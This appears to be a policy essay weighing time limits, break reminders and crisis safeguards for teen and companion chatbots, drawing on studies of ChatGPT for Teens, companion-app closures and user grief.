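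Child-safety experts mostly doubt that the protections work. When ChatGPT for Teens launched in August, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* supported the idea of a separate experience for minors and asked for evidence. Torney heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, whose research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, ran the same tests before and after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts. In October, the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

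Some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but in teen mode ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. Test accounts registered to adults did not switch to teen mode over many days, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. A teenager with such an account would not get the teen version's reminders. These serious findings are better evidence for repairing the safeguards than for a permanent ban, since the institute's own demand ends when the product improves.

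#### ITIF's case against copying social media rules

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes mandatory limits altogether. Ambrose is an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. In the report, published in August, she argues that legislators are reusing rules that failed for social media. She writes that government time caps undermine parents, require more age checks, and will probably face lawsuits under the First Amendment, which protects access to speech. Children can also evade the caps by using a second account or a parent's. She considers "addiction" an inaccurate term for chatbot use, and thinks chatbot providers should be as free as streaming services to decide whether to show break reminders.

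South Korea's curfew and the borrowed identities in China support her point about evasion, but children could evade the parental limits she prefers in the same ways. The comparison with streaming is weak because a film doesn't answer a viewer who confides in it. Consistency could also justify putting reminders on both streaming services and AI assistants.

Her objection about parents is better, but one design largely meets it. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, says products should have a built-in time limit "that a parent can then change". Parents keep the final say, so Golin and Ambrose differ mainly about what should happen when a parent does nothing. Golin says most parents do nothing, partly because companies make the tools hard to find. Meta's settlement follows his approach,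 with a two-hour limit that only a parent can lift.

Many parents may not know which app to limit. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts in Reddit forums for parents and for teenagers. Parents and teenagers named general assistants about equally often (in 22% and 20% of posts), but parents named companion platforms only about half as often as teenagers did. Parents who post on Reddit are not typical, and those who don't may know even less. This favours a default limit for companion apps in particular.

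Ambrose's own proposal could help with age checks. She wants operating systems to offer a "child flag" that a parent sets once on the device and apps then read, without anyone scanning a face or an identity card. She intends it for blocking age-restricted content, but it could also switch on a default time limit. It would miss children whose parents never set it, so it can't fully replace the provider's own checks.

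### Cutting off someone in crisis

No published study appears to have followed people whose chats closed during a crisis. The closest evidence is in Namvarpour and colleagues' September study, where a user reported having a panic attack after waking to find a companion site down. This is one person's report of an outage, but a hard limit imposed without warning would look much the same to the user.

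Letting a chat continue is not necessarily safer than ending it, because the model's safeguards may have weakened after several hours. Still, an assistant should not send a notice that time is up to a person who has just written that they want to die.

Anthropic deals with this by telling Claude not to close chats with people at risk, which works only if the software recognises them. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, and no parental alerts were sent. Alerts came only on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. Suppose a nightly limit would close 100,000 teenagers' chats, and 100 of those teenagers are in crisis. If the software recognises 75 of them, an exemption keeps their chats open, but the limit still cuts off the other 25.

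The closing screen should therefore not depend on detection. It could show everyone a crisis line and a button marked "I need help now", which reopens the chat for that purpose only. Some teenagers would press it to get more time, but the button would still be worth having. Dismissible reminders mostly avoid the problem, although the software should hold them back for a few turns after someone mentions self-harm.

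### Grief when a companion changes or disappears

There is much more evidence about losing a companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases since 2023 in which a platform changed, restricted or closed an AI that people used for company. For 19 of them, it compares Reddit posts from the 90 days before with posts from the two weeks after, using about 7 million posts and comments. Software classified each for signs of states such as anxiety, stress and loneliness, and a comparison with three unrelated forums helped filter out general trends.

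After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 6%. These are small changes. If 5% of posts had expressed anxiety before the event, about 5.5% would afterwards. The odds of suicidal expression rose by an estimated 11.5%, but the 95% interval includes zero, so there may have been no average rise.

The type of event mattered more. The odds of suicidal expression were about 46% higher after changes that removed something the relationship depended on, such as the companion itself or a form of intimacy, than after changes that left the relationship intact, and the interval for this difference excludes zero. The odds of loneliness were 49% higher when the platform offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export chats, than when it did.

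These are changes in forum posts, not in diagnosed health. Upset users have more reason than contented ones to post the day after a ban, so the share of distressed posts can rise even if nobody's health gets worse. The researchers also generally included a change only if it either removed access completely or had drawn visible objections from users. The results are therefore good evidence that some people suffer when they lose a companion, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many.

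Other studies suggest that the loss is specific to companions. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), users expected to mourn their Replika more than anything else in the study except a pet. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a comparison in which users showed stronger reactions of loss when Replika removed erotic roleplay than when OpenAI moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A hard limit on an assistant should therefore cause less grief than one on a companion, though some people use ChatGPT as a companion too.

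How the relationship ends also seems to matter. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) analysed about 800 posts from five Reddit communities. People who thought the change to their companion was reversible often got stuck trying to restore it, and one described a "cyclical sequence of pain" that he could not stop. People who ended the relationship themselves found closure more often, though this may be because they were already readier to leave. Choosing to leave can still hurt. A married man who deleted an app to protect his family wrote that he felt empty and broken.

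This applies far more to bans and closures than to reminders or nightly limits, which leave the companion available the next day. The remedies for bans are fairly clear. Platforms can give notice, let users export their chats, phase the change in, and state plainly whether it is permanent. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced the sense of loss, especially among more attached users. Do and colleagues' own data showed no clear immediate benefit from advance notice, but they had few events to compare. Only eight of the 30 platform changes came with any practical help.

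Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose companions with a planned end. They drew theirs as a cloud that eventually disperses, and it reminds users that the skills they practised "leave with you, not with me". Knox and colleagues cite the Tamagotchi, a 1990s virtual pet, as a precedent. Children were upset when theirs died of neglect, but some well-kept Tamagotchis found a partner and moved away instead. A happy departure may be easier to accept than a deletion. Nobody has tested either idea on people who have talked to a companion for a year, and an emotional farewell could make users more attached rather than less.

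### Less careful services and lost work

A limit harms users if it sends them to a less safe service. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge, and points to the popularity of apps for romantic and sexual roleplay. According to *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, an ecosystem of pornographic chatbots has grown up outside the well-funded companies.

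Users attached to an AI companion do move to another service when they lose it completely. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, many of the 58 users in a study that Do and colleagues cite tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. Posters in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study moved chat logs and character descriptions from ChatGPT to the companion app Kindroid, or "reincarnated" a companion on Gemini. The new service is not always less careful than the old one, as Gemini shows. But these people had lost a companion permanently, and no study shows that a reminder or a two-hour cap makes anyone leave.

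The risk is greater with stricter limits, which is a reason to prefer mild ones where they are enough. A provider that closes companion-style chat to teenagers could keep its general assistant open to them, so that a 15-year-old with a question about contraception doesn't have to take it to a pornographic chatbot.

Lost work has received even less study. A pop-up doesn't erase any work, and most chat apps save the conversation when a limit closes it. Users mainly lose context and momentum. Bing's turn cap made people start again with a model that had no record of the first half of the task. When the companion app Chai tried showing users only their last 14 days of chats, they complained that they could no longer revisit or resume older ones. A hard limit could do more damage if it stops an agent halfway through changing a set of files, because a half-finished change may be worse than none.

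An early warning and a saved summary would prevent most of this, as long as the app also lets a running task finish. Chen and Gero list an earlier design that gradually obscures the screen after prolonged unintended use, which gives people time to prepare to stop. That would suit a long, casual chat better than work on a spreadsheet the user still has to read.

### Are reminders a token measure?

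Other critics think that reminders do too little. Ambrose predicts that warnings and disclosures will become, like cookie banners, "a meaningless box for platforms to check". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours much more regulation than she does, distrusts voluntary features, because companies can quietly withdraw them. It wants a legal *duty of care*, under which companies would have to test for foreseeable harms to minors, publish the results and prevent those harms.

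The results from gambling and TikTok suggest that the critics are right that a dismissible reminder does little. It also comes too late for many of the worst failures. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes how testers posing as teenagers discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for 15 minutes, 30 minutes and up to an hour without setting off a parental alert. The teen version's break reminder reportedly appears after 90 minutes, so none of these conversations would have reached it, whereas better replies would have helped from the first message.

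Better replies would not solve every problem. A student who used a chatbot until four in the morning would still be exhausted at school, even if the chatbot answered every message safely and kindly.

The further claim that reminders distract from fixing what chatbots say has little support so far. A pop-up takes almost no engineering effort, and OpenAI improved ChatGPT's answers in long conversations during the same months it introduced reminders. Legislators were also not satisfied with reminders, since California and New York both passed stricter laws within a year of their notice rules taking effect. Legislators might have acted sooner without the earlier rules, but nothing in the record suggests that.

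Parents are more likely to be misled than legislators. The Youth AI Safety Institute worries that ChatGPT for Teens could give them false confidence in guardrails that often fail, and a visible reminder may add to that confidence. A father who sees "time for a break" on his daughter's screen could reasonably assume that the software is watching over her, when it has only timed 90 minutes of use. OpenAI could correct this by adding a sentence to its parental controls saying that the reminder measures time and does not check what the conversation is about.
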